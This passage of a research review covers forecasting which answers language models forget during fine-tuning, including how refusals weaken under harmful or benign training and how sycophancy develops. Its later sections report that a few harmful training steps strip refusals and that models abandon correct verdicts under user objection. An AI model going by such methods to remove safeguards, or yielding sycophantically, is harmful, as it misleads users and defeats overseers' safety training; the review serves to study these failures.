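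Forecasts also got worse as corrections accumulated. On one FLAN-T5 model, the representation-based forecaster's F1 fell from 40 after 10 corrections to 12 after 200. Keeping every earlier warning active raised the F1 after 200 corrections to 23. The forecaster had learned from single corrections to the original model, and the model had changed a great deal by the 200th.

### Replaying the examples at risk

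A forecast is useful if developers can act on it, for example by replaying the at-risk examples during the update. In maximally interfered retrieval, an older method that Aljundi and colleagues proposed in 2019, the developer takes a trial training step on the new data, measures how much the loss rises on each example in a small random sample of old ones, and replays those with the largest rise. The method needs no trained forecaster, but it can find only the at-risk examples in its sample. If 3% of old answers are at risk, a sample of 100 contains about three.

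Jin and Ren compared these choices while correcting a series of errors in one model. Each method replayed the same number of examples, training the model to reproduce its original outputs. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the old examples as a percentage of the starting accuracy, which was about 50%, so a loss of 9.3% is about 4.7 percentage points.

| Old examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
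|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Random | 5.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Maximally interfered | 5.0% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Flagged from past flips | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Flagged by the representation-based forecaster | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Those that really flip | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Replaying the examples forecast to flip did nearly as well as replaying the ones that actually flip. Forecast replay also helped on questions from the same tasks that were outside the replay pool. On these, FLAN-T5 Large scored 41.1% after corrections without replay, 42.8% with random replay and 44.8% with forecast replay.

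F1 was a poor guide to the value of a forecast. On the 3B model, the forecaster beat the record of past flips by less than two points of F1, yet replaying the examples it chose cut the loss from 1.2% to 0.1%. One possible reason is that the forecaster's selection changes with each correction, while the record of past flips always selects the same examples.

Developers with spare compute may not need the forecaster, because they can replay more random examples instead. Jin and Ren write that replaying three batches of examples forecast to be forgotten worked as well as replaying between 6 and 15 random batches. Their table implies fewer than six, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

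### A table of updates and examples

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) moved from studying single corrections to studying whole tasks. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo on 85 tasks, starting from the same weights each time. After each run, they measured how much the loss rose on about 142,000 passages from the model's pretraining data. The results form a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each passage.

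If some passages are fragile whatever the model learns, the matrix should have a simple structure. Here is an invented one with three tasks and four passages:

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Passage D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Task 2** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Task 3** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If the tasks have strengths of 1, 2 and 2, and the passages have fragilities of 1, 1, 2 and 3, multiplying strength by fragility reproduces every entry in the toy matrix except the four for A and B after tasks 2 and 3, where each product is 2. These products form a single component, so their matrix has rank one. This component explains 89% of the variance in the toy matrix.

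A second component accounts for the rest, with values of 0, 1 and −1 for the tasks and 1, −1, 0 and 0 for the passages. Multiplying each task's value by each passage's value gives the amounts to add to the first component. With these added, A is forgotten more after task 2 and B more after task 3, so the ranking of the passages depends on the update.

On the real matrices for OLMo, one component explained more than half of the variance, and three explained at least 69%. The first component can be read as general fragility, and the others as dependence on what the model learned. But the first component's share overstates the role of the passages, because it also includes differences in how much damage the tasks do overall.

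Newer models were harder to compress in this way. On a common set of 19 tasks, three components explained more than 88% of the variance for the older models Pythia and MPT, about 75% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 65% for OLMo 2. An experiment with rotated digits suggests that breadth of knowledge is one reason. When small networks learned rotations outside the range they already knew, one component explained more than 80% of the variance, compared with about half when the new rotations fell inside that range.

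Raising OLMo's learning rate to two and a half times the usual value increased forgetting and made its pattern simpler, with the share explained by three components rising from 75% to 96%. General fragility may therefore predict the effects of a destructive update better than those of the careful updates developers try to make.

When Jin and Ren repeated the fine-tuning on eight tasks with a different seed, the rises in loss correlated at 0.94 with those from the first run. Chance therefore accounts for little of the variation that a few components leave unexplained. Most of it probably depends on the particular pairing of task and passage.

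### Similar topics don't predict forgetting

It would be convenient if updates mainly damaged old material that resembles the new. Jin and Ren tested four measures of the relation between a task and a passage, and compared them with the actual rise in loss on the smallest OLMo model:

| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.02 |
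| Passage's gradient against the task's gradient | 0.06 |
| Passage's gradient against the change in weights | −0.003 |

A gradient lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The last measure applies the first-order approximation from the section on why answers flip to a whole fine-tuning run at once, so its failure is surprising. The approximation may become inaccurate over the 1,000 steps of a run. The researchers also compressed the gradients with a random projection, which could have added enough noise to hide a weak relation.

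This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training on invented place names damaged a model's knowledge of real places more when the invented names looked realistic. In their experiment, the new and old facts had the same form and competed for the same answers. Across 85 unrelated tasks and a broad sample of text, resemblance may matter too rarely to produce a correlation.

### Thirty measurements to predict the rest

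Because the contents were of so little help, Jin and Ren predicted forgetting from the matrix itself, much as a streaming service recommends films by comparing a viewer's few ratings with other viewers' ratings. After fine-tuning a model on a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 random old examples and estimated the rest of that task's row from the patterns in earlier rows.

They tested this on actual flips with an instruction-following version of OLMo. The best method, which fits a few components as above, reached an F1 of 58.2 on tasks from familiar collections, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A much simpler method scored 55.8. It adds one number for each task to one number for each example, so it ranks the examples in the same order for every task. On tasks from unfamiliar collections, the two methods scored 42.9 and 43.6, so modeling how forgetting depends on the update did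 not help there.

The method saves computation but gives little early warning. Developers need a library of earlier fine-tuning runs on the same model, and they must finish the new run, or at least start it, before they can take the 30 measurements. The method makes sense for someone with 100,000 old examples to check, but someone with 1,000 important behaviors could test them all.

Replaying the predicted examples reduced forgetting on unseen pretraining passages more than random replay did, and the difference was statistically significant in most settings. It barely helped on standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning on four new tasks lowered the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 39.9% to 21.0%. The score was also 21.0% with random replay, and 21.1% with replay of the predicted examples.

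### Does fragility belong to the item or the update?

Both of these studies suggest that, within one model, the item matters more than the update. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) used deliberately harmful updates and reached a similar conclusion about whole tasks. Their 21 tasks consisted of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the correct answers for one task, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers, and finally tested it on new questions from all 21 tasks.

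How much the model forgot depended mostly on which task was tested, rather than which task's answers were scrambled in training. Training on science questions with scrambled answers left its answers to other science questions largely intact but made it answer at random when judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Performance on many tasks fell more after training on another task's scrambled answers than on their own. The model retained commonsense reasoning well but easily lost its ability to judge grammar and entailment. GPT-J and the much smaller GPT-2 showed broadly the same pattern when trained on their own scrambled answers.

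Difficulty didn't explain which tasks survived. Low confidence partly explained differences between tasks, but within a task, the model's confidence in an answer did not predict whether it would forget that answer. But Sheng and Lu found that confidence predicted individual flips on multiple-choice questions fairly well when a new version replaced a model. Random labels push every answer toward chance, which may make the original margin matter less, though Zhang and colleagues offer no tested explanation.

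However, an item's fragility depends on the model, not just the question. Cacioli, who measured reliable change in repeated answers, found that across 431 questions, the changes in the Llama update had a correlation of only 0.11 with those in the Qwen update. Llama became worse at physics and Qwen at law. Both the model family and the update differed, so this result can't separate their effects. But it suggests that a list of questions that broke in one company's model may not predict what will break in another's.

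A history of flips is therefore most useful to developers who repeatedly update the same model in similar ways. They can record which behaviors each trial update breaks and watch those most closely in the next update. This record will miss a behavior that breaks for the first time because an update teaches something new. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, for example, the model forgot one group of facts but retained another it had learned equally well.

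### How much will an update break in total?

A less ambitious forecast would estimate the total damage without identifying which answers are at risk. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this damage depends on how far the update changes the model's outputs on the new task. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(old ‖ new), averaged over prompts from the new task. The measurement requires no tests of old behaviors.

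They first studied small networks that had learned to classify both clothing and digits. They fine-tuned these networks to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much the networks forgot about clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved.

They also changed the divergence directly. In this task, any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Suppose the old network gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for the other even digits and 0.2 for the odd ones. The closest output that is always correct gives the odd digits zero probability and scales up the rest, to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for the other even digits. Labeling every even digit "0" would also be correct, but it would move the network much further from its old output. Networks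 trained on the closest correct labels forgot less than those trained any other way. This suggests that the divergence, or something closely tied to it, affects forgetting rather than merely accompanying it.

In language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation. The researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning, which trains on supplied answers, or reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model has generated itself. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting at the same performance on the new task. Training on its own answers keeps the model's outputs closer to its old ones.

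In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they doubt that divergence explains forgetting in general. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across their models, tasks and training methods. The table shows their results for a small Llama model trained on MMLU.

| Training | Divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
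|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the original model's own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 points |

Divergence separates reinforcement learning from the other two methods but usually ranks those two in the wrong order. In four of the six combinations of model and task that Chen and colleagues report, the supervised run with less divergence forgot more. Divergence is even less reliable for comparing forgetting between tasks. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle gave the Llama model a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while supervised training on MMLU gave a small Qwen model a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. The mixed results on context distillation described earlier also suggest that divergence is an unreliable predictor of forgetting.

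The disagreement is mostly about how far the rule extends. Divergence on the new task seems to distinguish gentle training methods from destructive ones. There is only weak evidence that it can rank similar updates to a language model or set a safe limit across tasks. In the matrix, divergence estimates how much forgetting a task causes overall, but it doesn't show which examples are fragile.

The order of the training examples matters too. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers that models produced during reinforcement learning and used them for supervised training, once in the original order and once shuffled. They measured how far the success rate on each problem ended below its best level during training. This shortfall was larger with the original order in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to program,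 it averaged 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. A forecast based only on the contents of an update would have predicted the same amount of forgetting for both orders.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why divergence on the new task is an unreliable guide. It proves that divergence on the old task limits how much performance on that task can change, but argues that restraining divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that penalizing divergence on replayed data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. But divergence on old behaviors comes late as a forecast, because engineers must run the new model on those behaviors to measure it, and by then they can check the answers directly.

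## Bounds on the chance that a fact is forgotten

Most of the forecasts described so far rank answers by risk. A ranking helps an engineer decide what to check first, but it doesn't give the probability that any one answer will fail. Suppose a model's chances of forgetting two facts are 1% and 2% in one update, and 40% and 80% in a harsher one. The ranking is the same in both updates, so a signal that ranks the facts correctly gets the same score in both. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, describes how a method can similarly separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones and still give all of them a risk that is much too high.

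For an important answer, an engineer would want an upper limit on the probability of failure. This probability is defined over repeated training runs, so if a fact has a 5% chance of failing, the model would forget it in about 5 of 100 repeats of the update. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict the spread of results across such runs.

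The heuristic formula from Kaplan and colleagues only ranks facts, and the guarantee for tabular models covers the average of many refits, not any single refit. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, compute a bound on the chance that each fact is forgotten and test it on new training runs.

### From a reference run to a bound

Su and Zhang used four Qwen3 models and one Llama model, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, a model first learned 320 invented facts, each linking a made-up entity to one of four labels, and then 128 new facts of the same kind. They tracked 64 of the old facts. In the other experiments, they trained the model on 256 false statements and tracked 64 real facts about other subjects that it already knew. They trained LoRA add-ons, usually for 40 steps, and tested the facts every ten steps. A fact counted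 as forgotten if the model got it wrong at any test, even if it answered correctly later.

The procedure has three stages:

1. **Reference run.** The researchers carry out the update once and record each fact's margin, measured here in log-probability. The distance a is the lowest margin during this run, minus a safety allowance of 0.01.
2. **Probes.** They return to a point in the run, nudge the weights slightly in one direction, and replay the remaining steps with the same examples in the same order. Then they do the same with the opposite nudge. If the margin ends at 0.71 after one nudge and 0.69 after the other, and the nudges are 0.04 apart, the response is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. They repeat this from several points in the run, for eight directions to which the margins are especially sensitive.
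3. **Bound.** They use the responses to calculate how far the margin could wander if the examples came in a different order.

The bound is

chance of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

V is the variance in the margin expected from the random order of the examples. The researchers estimate it from the probes and double it for safety. The largest step, c, is the most that chance could move the margin in one training step. Because training caps the size of every gradient, c equals twice the learning rate times the cap times the largest response. With a learning rate of 0.012, a cap of 1 and a largest response of 0.5, c is 0.012.

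R accounts for changes in the responses during the run. For example, a nudge at step 10 might shift a margin by 0.05 at step 20 but only by 0.01 at step 40. The calculation uses the responses at the end of the run for every test, and R is the largest error this could cause at an earlier test. Subtracting R from a gives the distance that remains even if the error is that large.

The formula comes from an inequality that David Freedman proved in 1975 for martingales, which are random processes whose next value is on average the same as the present one. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, explains that small deviations behave much as they would under a normal distribution with variance V, while large deviations are somewhat more likely, by an amount that depends on c. The inequality also limits the chance of crossing the boundary at any time, not just at the end,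 so it covers facts that the model forgets and later recovers.

Suppose a fact has a = 1, V = 0.02 and c = 0.02:

| Change in responses | Distance left | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 1.0 | 0.000000007 |
| R = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.00005 |
| R = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |

Su and Zhang certify a fact if its bound is below 0.05. The fact in the example passes easily with R = 0.3, but a bound of 79% is too high to certify it. If R is as large as a, no distance remains and the formula gives no bound. The 5% threshold applies to each fact separately. To keep the chance of losing any of 20 facts below 5%, their bounds must add up to less than 0.05.

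The bound covers only the random part of an update in the flip formula. The systematic push is already visible in the reference run. About 35% of the tracked facts were wrong at some point in that run. The method gives bounds only for the rest, which are called "eligible".

### Why an accurate local model fails over a whole run

The responses predict small changes well. Su and Zhang tested this by moving the weights slightly in new combinations of the eight directions. At a low learning rate, the predicted and measured changes in margin had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 across six models. At higher rates, the correlations were 0.939 to 0.995.

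They built five forecasts of forgetting on these responses, but all five failed on new data by criteria fixed in advance. One gave each fact a probability of being forgotten, and its average error was 0.060, just over the limit of 0.05. Another used drift in the responses to rank facts by how badly the model would predict them. Its rank correlation was 0.64 on the original facts and 0.08 on new ones. A third predicted that changing the direction of random noise would change the forgetting rate by 14.5 points, but the difference was 3.2 points. A fourth predicted how far runs would diverge but not in which direction.

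The remaining failed forecast matters most for using margin as a warning sign. Su and Zhang had predicted that if two training histories left a model with the same margins, further training would have the same range of results, but the ranges differed. Two models can therefore have the same margin on every tracked fact and still face different risks of forgetting.

The main problem is that retraining moves the weights beyond the range where the researchers had checked the predictions. In the smallest Qwen3 model, they had checked weight changes of up to 0.08, while forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4. The random part of a 40-step run alone moves the weights by about 0.77, so every run leaves the checked range whether or not the model forgets anything. Even at 0.08, the predictions had a relative error of 37%. Su and Zhang also prove that two training processes can behave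 identically inside a checked region and still give completely different probabilities for what happens outside it, so more testing inside the region can't solve the problem.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found that such predictions lose accuracy as training continues. They gave single training examples slightly less weight, kept everything else in the run identical, and compared the predicted effects on test examples with the real ones. For BERT, the predictions were good after a few steps, but their correlation with the real effects soon fell to around zero. In related runs where they gave some examples extra weight, the distance between the original and altered models grew exponentially.

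Growth can be slower than exponential, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* when they disturbed an image classifier's weights once. They also found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable in fine-tuning. A local model may therefore stay useful for longer in some updates than in others, and we can't tell how long from its accuracy at the start.

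The same difficulty affects other methods. *CFA* (2026) analyzes forgetting in reinforcement learning with a local approximation, but early in training, runs leave the region where the approximation is reliable. Its certificate therefore has to be checked after training and can't serve as a guarantee beforehand.

### How the bounds did on new runs

Freedman's inequality applies to a simplified, linear version of the margin. Because the models leave the checked region, it guarantees nothing about them directly, so Su and Zhang tested whether the bounds also hold for real models. They used 112 conditions, each a combination of model, facts, learning rate and seed. In nearly all of them, they repeated the update 32 times, with the examples in a new order each time.

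They compared the complete bound with two others that set R to zero. One is a simplified version of the complete bound, and the other is a more cautious bound, based on the Azuma inequality, that assumes the largest possible variance. A bound failed in a condition if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. In the last column, a fact-run is one certified fact in one repeat of the update.

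| Rule | Eligible facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 fact-runs |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Azuma bound | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |
| Every fact with R below a | 31.0% | 0 | 0 of 44,976 |

Zero failures is a strong result even though forgetting was rare. The models forgot roughly 2.9% of all eligible facts, so randomly selecting as many facts as the complete bound did would have produced about 980 failures. The evidence is weaker than 34,256 independent trials would be, because facts in the same run can fail together and some conditions had no forgetting among eligible facts. The test within each condition is also lenient. If a fact's bound is 5% but its true risk is 20%, the test would miss the problem about 70% of the time.

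The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a on all of them. On these facts, the final margin varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. At that ratio, the example above, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, would have an actual standard deviation of about 1.5, which is more than the distance to the boundary. A large R seems to indicate that the responses measured on one run won't describe the next.

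Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, so they tested it on 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on three facts, all with R ≥ a, but three failures are too few to establish where failures occur.

The complete bound seems to work mainly because it excludes these facts. The last row of the table applies only that exclusion, without the rest of the formula, and the models forgot none of the facts that remained there either. Even after doubling, the variance estimate was too low for most facts with R below a. The bound still held because nearly all the facts it certified were far from the boundary relative to the actual variation in their margins. Its exact values are therefore less trustworthy than its record, and a bound of 0.00005 isn't good evidence that the true risk is that small.

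This safety comes with many false alarms. Most facts with R at least as large as a survived every test run, but the complete bound can't certify any of them. It certified only about 15% of all tracked facts, including the ones that were never eligible.

Some of this protection doesn't require probes. Su and Zhang also tried certifying every fact whose distance a was at least 0.66, a threshold they had fitted to earlier conditions. This rule also had no failures in the 112 conditions, and the models forgot a fact it had certified only five times. It certified about 13% of eligible facts, and using the probes nearly doubled that number. The probes may not help at all with ranking facts by risk, since the distance a ranked them better than the simplified bound did in five of the six conditions where the researchers compared the two.

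### A screen that fitted only the old conditions

Before they found the pattern in R, Su and Zhang tried to make the simplified bound usable by screening conditions. For each condition, they divided the distance a of every certified fact by √V and took the median. If the median was at least 30, they used the simplified bound for the whole condition; otherwise, they used the Azuma bound. On the earlier conditions, this certified 64% of eligible facts with no failures.

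In the main study on newly trained models, the screened bound failed in 5 of 31 conditions, one more than the limit set in advance. One of these conditions had a median of 45, well above the threshold, but the simplified bound failed on 9 of its 31 certified facts. A condition with a high median can still contain a few facts whose responses change too much, because the median describes only the typical fact.

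### When the bound is worth computing

The results cover LoRA with plain gradient descent, over 40 or 80 steps, and 64 tracked facts per condition. Most real fine-tuning runs are longer, and many use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam, the measured effects stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. An engineer also can't reuse a bound for another starting model. The number of times one Llama model with the same settings forgot eligible facts ranged from 0 to 210 depending on the seed.

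The probes take a lot of compute because each one replays part of the run. At 40 steps they use as much compute as a median of 38 ordinary runs, and at 80 steps as much as 68. An engineer could instead repeat the update 59 times. If the model retained a fact every time, the chance of that fact being forgotten would be below 5% with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Repeating the update requires no assumptions about responses, and at 80 steps it takes less compute than the probes.

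Both approaches are mainly useful when developers will run the same update many times, for example to adapt a shared model for many users. A developer who needs only one updated model can test the one from the reference run and release it if the important answers are still correct.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, restrict the update so that no prediction is needed. They calculate a region of weights around the old model in which every model meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the old task. If training moves the weights outside this region, the researchers move them back to the nearest point inside. The requirement then holds for any new data and any training method, apart from a small chance of error from estimating accuracy on a sample, but the restriction limits what the model can learn. In their experiments, the requirement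 applied to accuracy on a whole task, so individual correct answers could still become wrong.

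## Refusals and other safety behaviors under later training

A chatbot can word a refusal in many ways, so researchers can't check it against a stored answer as they can with a fact. They usually ask a judge, often another language model, to label each response to a dangerous request. A correct refusal has flipped if the judge labels the original model's response a refusal and the retrained model's response compliance.

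The number of flips depends on how responses are judged. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a search for standard refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 responses to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses (10.6%), and in 92% of those, the classifier rated the response safe even though it contained no standard refusal phrase. If an update taught a model to change the subject instead of refusing, the phrase search would count many flips and the classifier might count none.

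### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others reported that fine-tuning a chatbot can weaken its refusals even if the training data is harmless. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this can happen because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment.

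On 330 harmful requests, a chat version of Llama 2 began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers started each of the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2%, even though the base model had no safety training. For Gemma, a Google model, the share fell from 85% to 1%. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin its responses. The researchers also compared the token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models on harmful text, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens.

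Later training can quickly undo such a small change. A few steps of training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88%, and its token probabilities changed most at the start of the response. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 across five models to between 0.03 and 0.07 after training on harmful data.

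If one early choice determines the whole response, a refusal resembles a multiple-choice answer, and Sheng and Lu found the old model's confidence most useful on multiple-choice items. An engineer could compute a refusal margin from a single run as the log-probability of opening with a refusal minus that of opening with an answer. But many refusals share the same opening words, so an update that favors a different opening may make all of them less likely at once. Ordinary instruction data could have this effect because most of its examples begin by answering the question. The original margins would then be of little use for predicting how many refusals will fail, as in the shared collapse that Palit and colleagues studied.

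Safety training can also affect later tokens in a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that start harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several attacks. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first tokens also preserved more of the model's safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

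### Which refusals ordinary fine-tuning removes

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new models. They tested each on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they counted as weakened refusal.

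The kind of training data mattered most. In the main experiment, which trained seven of the models with LoRA, general instruction data weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions weakened it in only 3 of 42 runs, and those 3 all used the same model. The random seed also affected the outcome in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with LoRA, where some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't.

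The researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probe separated the two groups as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the response, the gap between the groups shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The models had evidently retained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but seem to have lost access to it. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

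The same probe provides the closest available test of whether anyone can predict which refusals will fail. Cao and colleagues compared the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with and those it still refused:

| Probe score just before the response | Median AUROC, range across models |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.45–0.68 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.70–0.96 |

The original model's score was a poor predictor of which refusals would fail after fine-tuning. Most of the requests that the fine-tuned model complied with had not been borderline for the original model. The fine-tuned model's score was a much better predictor, but it is available only after the update. Most of these failures are real changes from refusal to compliance, since seven of the eight original models had complied with at most 7.3% of the harmful requests.

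This result counts against the refusal margin but isn't conclusive, because the probe was trained to recognize harmful requests, not to compare possible openings. Still, its score at this token does seem to follow the tendency to refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chatbots often refuse by mistake.

The probe may be more useful during fine-tuning. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the gap had already shrunk to a median of 50% of its original size after an eighth of the training, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Because this median covers only those runs, it can't be used to estimate how often the probe would raise false alarms. Each model would also need its own warning threshold. One large Qwen model kept 57% to 76% of the gap even though its refusals had weakened, while several versions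 of Gemma kept only 42% to 50% with little increase in compliance.

Judging is another source of error. When the study's two judges assessed whether the model had complied, they agreed on 98.7% of responses after LoRA training, but on only 93.3% after training all the weights. A 1.3% disagreement rate hardly matters for a rise of 22 points in compliance, but it could account for much of a change of one or two points.

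Consistency under rewording is less well studied. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses 10,000 prompts, grouped by meaning, to find models that accept one wording and reject another. It focuses on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. Nobody appears to have measured the consistency of correct refusals, fine-tuned the model, and checked whether the inconsistent refusals failed first.

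### Which questions a model gives in on

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when they object. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks it question by question through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models.

In one of their 240 moral questions, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then have the user disagree. They run each question once with the verdict "wrong" and once with "acceptable". Models often change a verdict even without pressure, so the researchers also add a neutral remark in place of the objection and compute

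yielding = chance of a change after an objection − chance of a change after a neutral remark

The neutral remark works like a rerun control. This control matters because one early checkpoint changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

Models built from the same base model gave in to user disagreement on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model both come from the same version of Llama. On the peanut question, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

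Huang and Cai then tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the released model will give in on. They first made predictions from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error they could remove by also using whether the checkpoint gave in under pressure. The table covers six released models on the moral questions.

| Source of the prediction | Share of remaining error removed |
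|---|---|
| The shared base model | At most 15% |
| Best related model from the same base | At most 44% |
| The model's own checkpoint after preference training | 85–98% |

For one 70-billion-parameter model, the preference-training checkpoint also identified the 20% of questions on which the released model gave in most, with 90% precision. For a related model, precision was 50%, compared with 20% by chance. A list of weak spots therefore remained useful through the last, fairly mild stage of training, but not through all the training from base model to chatbot. The study doesn't count flips as such, because half of the planted verdicts are wrong and a model that abandons a wrong one has improved.

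Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generally adds the most and preference training adds little or none. Huang and Cai found that most models already gave in to users before either stage, and that later training could raise or lower average sycophancy. Unlike Huang and Cai's tests, those in *Don't Blame The Preferences* also measure habits such as validating the user's feelings.

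### Forecasting a trait from the training data

A forecast can also start from the new data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy as directions in a model's internal activations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is a difference between two averages:

v = mean activation when showing the trait − mean activation when avoiding it

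To forecast the effect of a dataset, developers compare its answers with those the model would have given to the same prompts, and measure how far the difference points along v:

projected shift = average of (a(training answer) − a(own answer)) · v / |v|

Here a is the activation for an answer. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, v / |v| is (0.6, 0.8), and activations for the training answers differ from those for the model's own answers by (1.0, 0.5) on average. The projected shift is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Subtracting the activations for the model's own answers matters because training on flattering answers will change a model little if it already flatters users as much.

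According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original experiments showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early checkpoints can still change the trait in the finished chatbot, so an update probably won't make an existing vector meaningless.

A broader test gave more modest results. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on each of 49 values separately and measured how each change affected 66 values. They checked whether values with similar vectors had moved together. The best methods based on activations, a group that includes persona vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where the highest possible score was about 0.89.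 Comparing written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. The test used general examples of each value instead of projecting the actual training data, so the original forecast might do better or worse.

Forecasts can correctly predict the direction of a change but misjudge its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also predicts unintended behavior from a model's internal representation of the training data. In one test with a Qwen model, it predicted that a behavior would appear in 23% of responses, but the behavior appeared in 63% after training. A keyword search of the data predicted no change.

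Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, let a language model read the training data instead. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will clearly increase one of 16 failures, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often that failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
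- how consistently the dataset pushes toward it
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior of any kind
- how often the model already fails in that way

The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models than any in its training data. About 22% of the cases were real increases. If the scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, and the riskiest tenth of cases are flagged, about two thirds of the flagged cases would be real increases, but they would include only 30% of all the increases.

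On its own, the existing failure rate did not predict whether the model would misbehave more after training. The AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than chance. One possible reason is that a failure that is already common has less room to increase.

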